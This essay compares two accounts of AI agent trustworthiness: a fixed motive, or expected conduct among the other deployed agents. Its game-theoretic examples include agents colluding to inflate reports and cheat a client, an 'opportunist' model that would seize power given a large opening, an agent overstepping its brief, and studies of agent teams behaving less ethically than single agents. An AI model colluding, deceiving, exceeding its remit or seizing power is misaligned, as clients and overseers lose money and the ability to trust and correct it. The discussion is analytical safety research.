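# Defining AI trustworthiness: a fixed disposition, or conduct among the other agents deployed

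## The question, and an example in which the two definitions disagree

Trustworthiness is the property that makes it right to rely on an AI system where its own choices could do harm. Interest in it has grown as companies have moved from chatbots, which answer questions, to AI agents. An agent is a program built on a language model that takes a goal from a person and works towards it over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. It has considerable freedom in how it does this, and the person relying on it seldom watches each step. It may also work beside other agents, some of which serve other people and run on other companies' models.

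An engineer who calls an agent trustworthy may mean either of two things. One is that the agent has the right motives, or whatever serves as motives in a machine, and would therefore behave well anywhere. The other is that people can expect it to behave well where it is deployed, among the agents it will meet there. Often an agent meets both definitions or neither, so nobody has to choose between them. People do have to choose when an agent with unchanging aims behaves well in one group and badly in another.

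### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

Trust is an attitude of the one who relies, while trustworthiness is a property of the one relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws this distinction and gives two clear conditions for trustworthiness, competence at the task and willingness to do it. Trust and trustworthiness don't always match, since people trust swindlers and distrust honest accountants. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, infers one agent's trust in another from how often it uses part of a limited budget to check the other's work. This measure describes the agent doing the checking, but doesn't show whether its teammate deserved to go unchecked.

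Reliability is a more ambiguous term. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean predictability. In this sense, relying on something means forecasting what it will do from its past performance, without considering its motives. Predictability is not enough for trustworthiness, because an agent that pads every expense claim is as predictable as one that pads none. Trustworthiness is also relative to a task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a surgeon who deserves complete trust in surgery but none outside it.

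Philosophers disagree about whether a trustworthy person's motives matter. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, the person need only be willing, for whatever reason, to do what others count on them to do, while on motives-based views the reason matters too. The two definitions of trustworthiness for AI systems differ in a similar way, and also over the role of the surrounding agents.

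On the **disposition account**, trustworthiness is a fixed fact about what moves the agent. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions; glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. A trustworthy agent therefore remains trustworthy from one deployment to the next, though badly behaved agents around it may prevent the disposition from showing. This is why the philosophers Kelp and Simion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, can say that a person in a bad environment fails to meet commitments and yet remains trustworthy.

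On the **population account**, trustworthiness is the agent's expected conduct given the agents around it. The population is the set of agents deployed together, described by the share of each kind, and "expected" means averaged over the partners the agent may meet. A change in the population can make a trustworthy agent untrustworthy, much as a tyre that is safe on a dry road is unsafe on ice. The other agents therefore affect whether the agent is trustworthy, as well as whether its trustworthiness is visible.

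*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate agents, treats trustworthiness as a property of the full deployed system, meaning the model's weights (its learned numbers), prompts, tools and guardrails. That list doesn't include other agents. An evaluation could still cover them, because the paper also calls for assessing each property over a representative range of scenarios, and a scenario can include other agents.

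Some philosophers object that trusting a machine is a category error, because a machine has no motives or commitments to betray. Manzini and colleagues answer that uncertainty about what a system will do is enough for the concept of trust to apply. The objection hardly affects the population account, which needs only conduct, but it is a more serious problem for the disposition account, which needs something in the system that functions as a motive.

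### The terms of game theory

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one party's action depends on what the others do. A standard case is the stag hunt, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Two hunters have set out after a deer and lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the deer, which succeeds only if the other does too, or catch a hare alone. Half a deer is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a failed deer hunt is worth 0.

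Those numbers are **payoffs**, which express how well an outcome serves a player's own aims. They need not stand for money, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts feeling guilty among the consequences a player may weigh. A player who is unsure what the other will do can calculate an expected payoff by multiplying the payoff in each case by the probability of that case and adding the results. A hunter who thinks the other is 80% likely to keep to the plan expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 from the deer, compared with a certain 1 from the hare.

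A **strategy** is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can tell apart. It can be as simple as "hunt the deer" or include conditions, such as "hunt the deer unless the other hunter looks tired". A **best response** is a strategy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do. If a hunter thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will hunt the deer, the best response is to hunt the deer too. At 30%, the expected payoff from hunting the deer is only 0.6, so the best response is to hunt the hare.

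An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. It is an equilibrium for both hunters to pursue the deer, because a hunter who gave up the chase alone would get 1 instead of 2. An equilibrium need not be good for the players or for anyone else their actions affect.

The last term is **type**. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist Harsanyi (1967) analysed games whose players do not know each other's payoffs, such as two competing firms with secret costs. These games lead to an infinite regress, because the first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided the regress by supposing that each player belongs to one of several types and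 knows its own type but in general not the other's. Both players know how probable each combination of types is. Harsanyi suggested picturing the players as individuals drawn at random from populations in which the types are mixed.

Harsanyi's types cover a player's beliefs as well as its payoffs. For trustworthiness, it is better to separate the two and use "type" mainly for what the agent wants. Otherwise an agent would change type whenever it revised its beliefs about the other agents, and we could no longer ask what happens when its aims stay the same but the agents around it change.

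### The reporting example

Suppose a client pays two AI agents for joint work out of a shared account. The two are paired at random from a large population and will not meet again, so neither has a reputation with the other to protect. Each reports its figures separately, either accurately or inflated. If both inflate, the reports agree, the client pays, and each agent gains 3. If only one inflates, the reports disagree, the client investigates, and the agent that inflated loses 6. An agent that reports accurately gains 0 whatever the other does.

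| The agent's report | Payoff if the partner is accurate | Payoff if the partner inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated | −6 | 3 |

Let q be the share of the population that inflates. An agent that inflates meets an inflating partner with probability q and an accurate one with probability 1 − q, so inflating is worth

3q − 6(1 − q) = 9q − 6.

Accuracy is worth 0 whatever q is, so inflating is the best response only when 9q − 6 is above zero, that is, when q is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the agent is indifferent between the two.

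The same agent behaves differently in two populations. In the first, half of the agents inflate (q = 0.5), so inflating is worth 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 and the agent reports accurately. In the second, four in five inflate (q = 0.8), so inflating is worth 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 and the agent inflates. Its training, instructions and goal of a higher payoff are the same in both populations, as are the payoffs in the table.

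The example has the same structure as the stag hunt, with inflation in place of the deer and accuracy in place of the hare. Inflating gives a high payoff when done jointly and a low one when done alone, while accuracy gives the same payoff either way. If joint inflation gains g and lone inflation loses l, the threshold is l/(g + l). This is 6/9 here and 1/2 for the hunters, who stand to gain or lose 1 by choosing the deer over the hare. The two cases differ morally because the agents' cooperation costs the client money, while the hunters' cooperation harms no other person. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classes unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion, one of its three basic ways in which groups of agents fail.

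Such an agent is a **strategic agent**, which means it picks whatever best serves its aims given what it expects others to do. An **unconditional agent** acts the same way whatever the others do. The two definitions mostly agree about unconditional agents. Under both, an agent that is always accurate because it cares about accuracy is trustworthy in both populations, and one that always inflates because it likes the money is not.

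The results differ for the strategic agent. The disposition account must give the same verdict at q = 0.5 and at q = 0.8, because the agent's motives are the same at both, and that verdict is surely that the agent is untrustworthy. Its accurate reports in the first population come from fear of a clash with an accurate partner. An agent that minded misreporting for its own sake would have different payoffs. If it subtracted 4 from its payoff whenever it inflated a figure, for instance, inflating would yield −1 beside an inflating partner and −10 beside an accurate one, and it would report accurately at every value of q. The agent in the example makes no such subtraction, so the second population isn't masking a good disposition. If either population masks anything, it is the first, which masks a readiness to cheat.

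The rule "inflate only when more than two thirds of the others do" complicates the disposition account because it is itself a fixed tendency. The account therefore cannot define trustworthiness by fixed tendencies alone, and has to hold that only fixed facts about an agent's goals count.

On the population account, the agent is trustworthy for this task in the first population and untrustworthy in the second. The client in the first population gets accurate figures from this agent every time and would gain nothing by choosing one with purer motives. That supports calling the agent trustworthy there, even though it will sound wrong to someone who thinks of trustworthiness as a matter of character. A drawback of this account is that "this agent is trustworthy" is incomplete unless one specifies the population, just as "the town is to the north" is incomplete unless one specifies north of where.

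The agent's behavior also depends on what it can tell about the population, since it acts on the q that it expects. If it cannot distinguish the two populations and thinks them equally likely, it expects q = 0.65. Inflating is then worth 5.85 − 6 = −0.15, so the agent reports accurately in both.

The two definitions disagree only when an agent's best response depends on how the other agents behave. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, defecting is better for a player whatever the other player does. If inflating were like that, a strategic agent would inflate in every population and fail both definitions.

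### Why the question matters in 2026

When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, groups of advanced AI agents were still fairly rare, though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars. Their report objected that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon be interacting. By June 2026, according to *Trust Between AI Agents*, people were increasingly handing coordination to groups of language-model agents, but trust between such agents had no standard measure and was not yet part of pre-deployment testing. In the position paper *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) likewise find that safety research has mostly studied single models, and they argue that agents that each behave well alone can take part in harmful group behaviour. Public figures on how often these groups mix models from different developers seem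 to be lacking. Some mixing is hard to avoid, though, wherever agents act for different people. For example, a buyer whose agent negotiates a price has no say over which company's model the seller uses.

Testing one system at a time makes sense on the disposition account. If trustworthiness is a fixed fact about the agent, a laboratory result holds everywhere, as long as the test revealed that fact. On the population account, the test covers only the population in the laboratory. Suppose the developer of the reporting agent tests it only with accurate partners. Inflating is then worth −6, so the agent won't inflate its report, no matter how many runs the developer does. The developer can publish that record in good faith, and a customer can then deploy the agent at q = 0.8, in a population the test didn't cover.

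The developer also does not control q once the agent is in use. An operator who assembles a whole team can choose its members, and *Trust Between AI Agents* recommends treating team composition as a design choice that can be governed. When agents from many companies interact, each company decides only which agents it contributes.

Having everything checked may not spare users from having to define trustworthiness. In the same study's simulated teams, the agent that never came to trust its teammates lost every scenario with adversity in it, and 99% of its deaths in the game came from the penalty for indecision, with hardly any from misplaced trust. The result comes from one artificial game whose designers set the penalty, so the exact figure is weak evidence about other settings. But checking takes time or resources in any real deployment, and people who can't check everything have to decide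 which agents may go unchecked, and alongside which other agents.

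## Trustworthiness as a fixed motive

On the disposition account, an agent is trustworthy if it would do what others rely on it to do, from the right kind of motive, across a stated range of situations. The range can include situations that never arise. For example, a bookkeeper who has never been alone with the cash box can be trustworthy with it, as long as she would leave the money alone if she were, and not merely because there is a camera.

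Anyone who uses this definition has to specify the range and the motive. The range needs stating because hardly anyone behaves well under every conceivable pressure. Philosophers still disagree about the motive. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists several disputes, including whether trustworthy people must care directly about those who trust them and whether their motive must come from realising that someone trusts them.

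### Goodwill and responsiveness

We can rely on a shopkeeper to keep poisoned food off the shelves because poisonings are bad for business. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that this is mere reliance, and that we trust the shopkeeper only if we also count on him to want his customers unharmed. When we trust someone, we depend on their goodwill. Fear, anger and regular habits don't amount to goodwill, since someone who wishes us harm can have all three. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

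Baier's definition of trust implies that a trustworthy person has goodwill that others can depend on. But goodwill isn't enough. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. She may mean well, but she is untrustworthy as a babysitter because she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her. An AI agent that reorganises a client's accounts when the client asked only for a total has the same fault.

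Goodwill is also hard to define. If it means friendly feeling, it excludes the conscientious doctor who doesn't much like her patients, but if it includes honesty, integrity and conscientiousness, it can mean any decent motive. The draft paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness* makes this criticism of Baier and of the philosopher Karen Jones's early work. It also gives the definition Jones published in 2012: B is trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and would treat A's counting on B as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason can be outweighed, but not easily. B might find the reason compelling because of different motives, such as a friend's affection or a doctor's professional conscience.

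Acting out of fear doesn't meet Jones's definition of trustworthiness. People who fear you keep close track of what you expect of them. But if they believe you can't retaliate this time, they no longer have any reason to do what you're counting on, even if they still fear you in general, so your reliance was never their reason. The strategic agent in the reporting example fails in the same way, because it inflates its reports once it has too few accurate partners to deter it, even though the client is counting on it as much as before.

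The words "with respect to A" matter when several agents work together, because a claim that an agent is trustworthy is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Two colluding agents could each treat the other's reliance as a compelling reason to inflate, and so be trustworthy with respect to each other while cheating the client. Baier likewise observed that conspiracy and exploitation thrive on trust as much as justice does.

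Jones's definition competes with others that accept any motive. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, for instance, calls people trustworthy if they are likely enough to act to our benefit, or at least not to our detriment, for us to consider cooperating with them. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* objects that this category is too mixed to be useful. People who behave well out of fear, vanity, habit or kindness share nothing except the behaviour, so there can be no general theory of how to encourage it. The population account is open to the same objection because it also ignores motives. The objection has less force when an operator is choosing between two agents for a known setting, because the operator can use the probability of good conduct without knowing where it comes from. But that probability may no longer hold if the setting changes, which makes the objection stronger.

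### Commitments and interests

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Katherine Hawley held that trust differs from reliance because the trusted person has made a commitment, not because of their motives. If you habitually bring too much lunch to work, a colleague may come to rely on the surplus, and has no complaint on a day when there isn't any. But if the two of you regularly eat together and had discussed that day's lunch, the colleague can reasonably feel betrayed. Distrust also requires a commitment. A summary of Hawley's work by the University of St Andrews points out that nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but it would be strange to say we distrust it.

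On this approach, a trustworthy person avoids making commitments they fail to meet. People can fall short by promising too much, even if they mean every promise. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, also described an opposite "clean-hands" vice of hedging every offer and never volunteering. Such people break no promises because they make none. Similarly, an AI assistant that refused every difficult request would have a spotless record but would not be useful.

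Hawley's approach only partly fits the disposition account. A person can be steady in keeping commitments, but the reason can simply be fear of a penalty. Suppose the strategic agent has committed to reporting accurately, and does so when half the population inflates its reports but not when four in five do. Its motives can't settle whether it is trustworthy, so the answer depends on which of those populations we include in the range of conditions we consider.

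Incentives are even more central in the work of the political scientist Russell Hardin. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, which the research project InterPARES Trust quotes, Hardin explains what he calls **encapsulated interest**. I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you an interest of your own in taking my interests into account. You are trustworthy towards me when my interests have become part of yours in this way.

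*From Trust to Trustworthiness* argues against Hardin using his own example, which comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer repeatedly lends army funds to a merchant, Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies they ever had an arrangement.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose each further loan would earn the merchant 20, and that he could gain 100 by keeping the current one. If he repays, another loan follows with probability p, and the same is true after each later loan. His expected future profit from repaying is then

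20p + 20p² + 20p³ + … = 20p/(1 − p).

He does better by repaying when the relationship is worth more than 100 to him, which is when p is above 5/6. At p = 0.9 it is worth 180, so he repays. When the posting ends, p falls to 0 and he keeps the money. He wanted profit throughout, and his conduct changed only because he no longer had the prospect of further business.

*From Trust to Trustworthiness* concludes that self-interest of this kind can't make anyone trustworthy, because the officer's expectations mattered to Trifonov only as a guide to his own profit. That seems right if trustworthiness is a matter of motive. But Hardin's account can also be read as defining trustworthiness in a way that already depends on circumstances. Hardin is concerned with circumstances between the two parties, whereas the population account brings in all the other agents present. Hardin's account extends easily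 to these other agents, since third parties affect what a relationship is worth. For example, a merchant with ten officers willing to lend has less to lose by cheating one.

Hardin does not count every incentive as a basis for trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, reports Hardin's view that when I hold a gun to your head, I can be so sure of your interest in obeying me that trust becomes irrelevant.

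### Whether an AI system can have the right motive

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that no machine can be trustworthy if trustworthiness requires a motive. The paper considers three families of accounts of trust. All three require the person who trusts to be confident in the other party, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, and people can stand in that relation to an AI system. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, add that the trusted party must act from goodwill. Ryan objects that a system that can't feel anything can't care about anyone, even if its programming imitates caring. Normative accounts add that the trusted party must be something we can properly blame when it fails, and Ryan holds that the blame for a machine's failures belongs to those who make and use it.

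The remaining accounts are rational ones, which treat trust as just a prediction about what someone will do. AI systems can meet this standard, but Ryan denies that it describes trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can rely on him as long as the law is in force. If they know why he behaves well, he can disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan concludes that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that calling them trustworthy helps companies avoid responsibility for what they build.

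Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks) and describes their apparent emotions as pre-defined, programmed responses. This description fits current agents poorly, since they choose their own steps across many kinds of task. But greater capability doesn't show that a system feels anything, so this part of Ryan's argument still holds despite the progress since 2020.

A better reply is that some accounts of trustworthiness don't require feeling. Ryan takes the affective account partly from Jones's early work, but Jones's 2012 definition requires only that another's reliance serve as a compelling reason. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains having a reason in terms of the role a consideration plays in deliberation. A system without feelings might conceivably give a user's reliance that role in its deliberation. This extends Jones's definition beyond the human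 beings she was writing about, and someone who thinks that only a conscious being can deliberate will reject the extension.

The worry about responsibility is easier to answer. We can call a bridge safe without excusing its engineers if it collapses, and a court can hold a developer liable for an agent that someone once called trustworthy.

Other replies change the model of trustworthiness. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock argue that existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full agents, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense, or reduce it to reliability. They propose treating an AI system as part of a larger institution and judging it as we judge institutions. On their account, a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the setting, and provides public evidence of both.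 This responsiveness replaces the goodwill in Baier's account, so a system can be trustworthy without having goodwill.

The proposal covers only AI that informs decisions about whether a person qualifies for some treatment, beneficial or harmful. It would cover a lender's scoring system but not an agent that bargains with other companies' agents. Extending it to such agents would be difficult because an agent and its trading partner usually belong to different institutions, and neither institution is responsible for how the two behave together.

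Trustworthiness can also be modeled on a contract. The developer states what the system will do and under what conditions, and the system is trustworthy if it does that. This resembles Hawley's view, except that the developer makes the commitment. Ferrario (2025) comes close to this model in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, though the paper is about when a retrained system is still the same system. For Ferrario, trustworthiness consists of the capabilities a system must maintain to work correctly in its context of use.

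Ryan's argument doesn't apply to the contractual model, because that model doesn't define trustworthiness by motive. The strategic agent fulfils a contract that requires accurate reports only where at most half of the agents inflate, but not one that requires them among any partners. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to consider the other agents, as in the population account.

### The definition in alignment research

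Olli Järviniemi, who works in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, proposed a more limited definition in 2024. Under this definition, a model is trustworthy if it does not deliberately fail its users when that would matter most. An agent that reads an invoice correctly but enters a different figure in order to profit would be untrustworthy in this sense, but one that misreads a smudged invoice by mistake would not.

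Järviniemi's definition separates trustworthiness from competence, which Jones includes in hers. A clumsy model can therefore be trustworthy even when its users have good reason not to give it the accounts. His definition also requires less of a machine than Baier's does, because the machine doesn't need goodwill and only has to lack a certain kind of intention. Ryan's point about feeling therefore doesn't rule out a machine being trustworthy in this sense, although the definition still assumes that something in the model works as an intention, since it refers to deliberate failure.

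Järviniemi later distinguished two standards. A model has **average**, or low-stakes, trustworthiness if on most inputs it isn't conspiring against its users to cause very bad outcomes. It has **worst-case**, or high-stakes, trustworthiness if it takes no very bad action at the moments that really matter. An agent that handles 9,999 payments of 100 euros honestly but steals one of 10 million behaves well on 99.99% of the payments, yet its client loses about 91% of the money.

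Average trustworthiness is the main concern when a model produces a large body of research that people can check in several ways, because the model would have to sabotage the work fairly consistently to do much damage. The worst-case standard applies where a single action can have large consequences.

The two standards also require different evidence. If a model is bad at keeping secrets, or at carrying out a plan across many separate tasks, that is strong evidence that it isn't conspiring on most inputs. It is much weaker evidence that the model wouldn't seize one obvious opportunity, which takes neither skill.

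Järviniemi adds that anyone arguing that a model is safe should say whether they expect it to miss the decisive moment or to recognise it and still behave well. Only the second expectation is a claim about the model's motives.

### The opportunist

The two standards differ most clearly on a kind of model that Järviniemi had earlier called an **opportunist**. It behaves well and says it is honest, but would still take a large enough opportunity to gain power. It has no hidden plan and may not know what it would do, so it isn't lying about its honesty. In 2024 Järviniemi thought it conceivable that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model, was an opportunist. He also thought opportunists relatively harmless compared with models that plan ahead to betray their users. He has since said he no longer fully endorses the classification in which he introduced the term, but the case tests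 the disposition account even if no actual model fits it.

Under the disposition account, if the stated range includes large openings, an opportunist is untrustworthy from the start, even if it does good work for years without encountering one. Under the population account, it is trustworthy among agents that never give it an opening.

It is harder to say what is wrong with the opportunist's motives, since nothing it wants today need be bad. One possibility is that it has a good motive of limited strength. In the reporting example, a dislike of misreporting worth 4 was enough to keep an agent accurate in every population, because joint inflation gained only 3. Now raise that gain to 10 and leave the loss from inflating alone at 6. With the dislike included, inflating is worth 10 − 4 = 6 beside an inflating partner and −6 − 4 = −10 beside an accurate one. If a share q of the population inflates,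 the expected payoff is

6q − 10(1 − q) = 16q − 10.

The agent now inflates whenever q is above 0.625, because more money is at stake, even though it dislikes misreporting as much as before. In general, an agent with a dislike of strength c is sure to stay accurate in every population only if c is greater than the gain g from joint inflation. For any finite c, a large enough gain will lead the agent to inflate in some populations.

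Baier recognised this limit in people. She wrote that anyone who depends on another's goodwill is vulnerable to the limits of that goodwill. The shopkeeper in her example may care about his customers only as long as this doesn't reduce his profits. If the range included every conceivable temptation, probably nobody, human or machine, would be trustworthy on the disposition account. A usable verdict therefore needs limits, for example that an agent is trustworthy with sums up to a certain size. But the size of the temptation can depend on who else is present, since a partner willing to collude may make possible gains that an agent could never get alone. Judging whether a deployment falls within the range therefore requires knowing something about the other agents in it.

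The opportunist might also have no desire for power until an opportunity creates one. In that case, even a complete and accurate list of the model's current motives would not reveal the problem. The disposition account would have to cover the motives an agent is liable to acquire as well as those it has. That extension is reasonable, and people do worry about what power will do to a decent person, but it gives the evaluator more to find out.

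### Predicting from motives, and finding them out

The disposition account is attractive because knowledge of a motive carries over to situations nobody has tested. Suppose a developer knows that its agent's dislike of misreporting is 4 and that the gain from joint inflation will never be more than 3. The developer can then predict accurate reports at every value of q without running any tests. The prediction also holds for partners that don't exist yet, which is useful when other companies keep releasing new agents.

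It is difficult to find out that an agent's dislike is 4. When half the population inflates, an agent with a dislike of 4 and an agent with none submit identical reports. With the original payoffs, their conduct differs only when q is above 2/3. An observer could then infer that the dislike was large enough for those stakes, but not how much larger a temptation it could withstand.

Asking the agent is easier, but not very informative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) considers a similar problem with AI companies that announce ethical principles. Rosenstock argues that such statements would show ethical intent only if they reliably accompanied ethical conduct. It therefore matters how easily someone can make the statement without the conduct, and a language model can produce the sentence "I am honest" with almost no effort, whatever its motives. The opportunist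 is an even worse case, because its claim to be honest is sincere but false.

A tester could give a model major opportunities to misbehave and see whether it takes them. Järviniemi points out that even a bad result would be hard to interpret. The model might be an opportunist, or the input might be so strange that it pushed a trustworthy model into a bad action. Similar doubts arise about people. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* notes that untrustworthy people can claim that a more pressing reason got in the way, and observers may disagree about whether to believe them. But we can usually assume that people have fairly steady motives, and we would need experiments to find out whether language models do too.

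## Trustworthiness as expected conduct in a given population

The population account defines an agent's trustworthiness as how well the people who rely on it can expect it to act among the agents it will meet. Nobody needs to know the agent's motives to calculate this, but they do need its strategy, a description of the population, and a measure of what each kind of conduct is worth to the people who rely on it.

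Let s be the agent's strategy. Let m be the population, in which a share m(t) of the other agents follows strategy t, so that the shares add up to 1. Let V(s, t) be the value of the agent's conduct, to those who rely on it, when its partner follows t. The trustworthiness of s in m is the average of these values, with each kind of partner weighted by how common it is:

T(s, m) = Σ m(t) V(s, t),

where Σ means adding up the terms for every t.

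Suppose an accurate report scores 1 and any other report scores 0. One agent can tell what its partner is doing and copies it, so its average score is 0.7 where 70% of partners are accurate and 0.2 where only 20% are. Another agent is careless and gets 60% of its reports right whoever its partner is, so it averages 0.6 everywhere. The copying agent is more trustworthy than the careless one in the first population and less trustworthy in the second, so neither can be called more trustworthy overall until someone specifies a population.

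The people relying on the agent decide what goes into V. If one large theft would ruin a client, the client can give that theft a huge negative value, so that even a small chance of it lowers the score. They should also use whatever they know about m. If 70% of agents are accurate but the client knows that this month's partner isn't, the 70% figure is no longer relevant.

### Three versions of the account

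The formula does not specify how the other agents respond to the new agent. In the **fixed-population** version, they behave exactly as before. In the **equilibrium** version, they adjust to the new agent, and we calculate its score at the resulting equilibrium. In the **contribution** version, the agent's score is the whole group's outcome with the agent minus the outcome without it.

An invented case shows that these versions can rank the same two agents differently. A bakery has 200 invoices a month. One agent already enters 100 of them, and the bakery is choosing between two candidates to enter the rest. Agent A would enter all 100 correctly and never check the existing agent's work. Agent B would enter only 90 correctly because it would spend part of its time auditing the existing agent. The audits would come too late to correct any entries, but they would expose any inflation, and the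 existing agent would then lose its whole fee.

The agent already in place is strategic. It inflates 20 entries a month, because its bank would notice more. It also enters 100 invoices for a florist, who has no auditor. Inflating pays slightly better at the bakery, so for now it puts all 20 inflated entries there. Each entry is worth 1 to its business if correct and 0 if wrong.

If the agent in place doesn't change its behavior, the bakery gets 100 + 80 = 180 correct entries with A and 90 + 80 = 170 with B, so A ranks higher. But beside B, the agent in place does better by moving its 20 inflated entries to the florist, which gives the bakery 90 + 100 = 190. Beside A, it has no reason to move them. B therefore ranks higher at equilibrium, with 190 correct entries to A's 180.

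We can measure contribution by counting the correct entries at both businesses. The total is 80 + 100 = 180 without a new agent, 180 + 100 = 280 with A, and 190 + 80 = 270 with B. A is ahead again, because B's audits only shifted the inflation from the bakery to the florist.

| Version | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed population (correct entries at the bakery) | 180 | 170 |
| Equilibrium (correct entries at the bakery) | 180 | 190 |
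| Contribution (added correct entries at both businesses) | 100 | 90 |

A ranks first again under the contribution version because that version also counts the florist, not because it subtracts the outcome without the agent. If we counted only the bakery, A would add 180 − 80 = 100 and B would add 190 − 80 = 110, the same order as at equilibrium. Choosing a version therefore partly means choosing whose interests matter. The bakery should look at the equilibrium, while a regulator or a marketplace that hosts both businesses should look at contribution.

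The fixed-population version works well enough for a single agent joining a market too large for it to affect, but it becomes inaccurate when others adapt, as in the bakery example. The equilibrium version may not give a single score. In a large population of strategic reporting agents, universal accuracy and universal inflation are both equilibria, so the same strategy scores 1 in one and 0 in the other. The contribution version can miss shared credit. If the bakery had two auditing agents, removing either would leave the inflation at the florist, so neither would get credit for keeping it away from the bakery, even though removing both would bring it back.

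### The argument from reliance

The case for defining trustworthiness in this way has three premises:

1. Trustworthiness should guide reliance.
2. What people rely on is an agent's conduct in deployment.
3. An agent's conduct in deployment depends on the other agents there.

The conclusion is that an agent's trustworthiness is relative to the other agents.

Jesse Clifton, who later co-wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues, took a similar view of safety in 2020. He modelled AI developers as players in a game whose moves are the agents they release. He argued that developers must consider more than "the safety of an agent's behavior in isolation", because other developers will release agents too. How an agent behaves depends on how the others are built, including what they regard as fair and how they form beliefs about the agents they face. Clifton's model assumes that each agent pursues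 exactly what its developer values, so making every agent loyal would not remove the danger he had in mind. But his claim is about how to evaluate safety, and someone who holds the disposition account could accept it without changing what they mean by "trustworthy".

The first premise follows from the definition of trustworthiness as the property that makes it right to rely on an agent. It holds when a client is deciding which agent gets access to a shared account, because the client needs to know which agent it is right to rely on. People also use the word to praise, and to explain why a broken promise feels like a betrayal. If these were its only uses, whether an agent counted as trustworthy might well depend on its motives.

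The second premise needs more care, because people often rely on conduct in situations that nobody can yet describe. A company that signs a three-year contract for an agent doesn't know which agents its suppliers will be using by the end. It could average the agent's score over the populations it thinks possible, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that half of the reporting agents will inflate throughout the contract and a 10% chance that four in five will. The strategic agent scores 1 in the first population and 0 in the second, so its average is 0.9. A more cautious company might look only at the lowest score, which is 0. If it requires a high score in every population it can imagine, it wants an agent that behaves well anywhere, which is what the disposition account requires, apart from the motive.

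The third premise is empirical and has experimental support. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, and each was modelled on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published standards of conduct for its models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. This was partly because single agents refused the work more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who assessed 74 proposals without knowing where they came from also found a gap.

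This is good evidence that a model's conduct can get worse when it works in a team, but weaker evidence that the other agents alone made the difference, because each team member also had a narrower job than the single agent. The transcripts suggest that members working on a small part of the problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. Changes in individual conduct also don't explain the whole gap. When a team member refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal among themselves, so the client got the bad proposal even though the refusing agent behaved as it should have. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, not that every model shows the gap.

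*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the multi-agent studies it reviews established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A defender of the disposition account can therefore argue that the models were already flawed and that working together exposed the flaw.

Several papers prove or assert that safety doesn't carry over from agents to groups. These results show why the contribution version is needed, but they don't support the third premise, because they don't show that an agent acts differently among other agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together when neither could reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which jointly unlock the third, like a deposit box that opens only with two keys. Two agents with one key each are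 harmless alone but can open the box together, even if each uses its key exactly as it would have alone, so the outcome can be worse without any change in conduct. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents that are each provably safe may be unsafe as a group.

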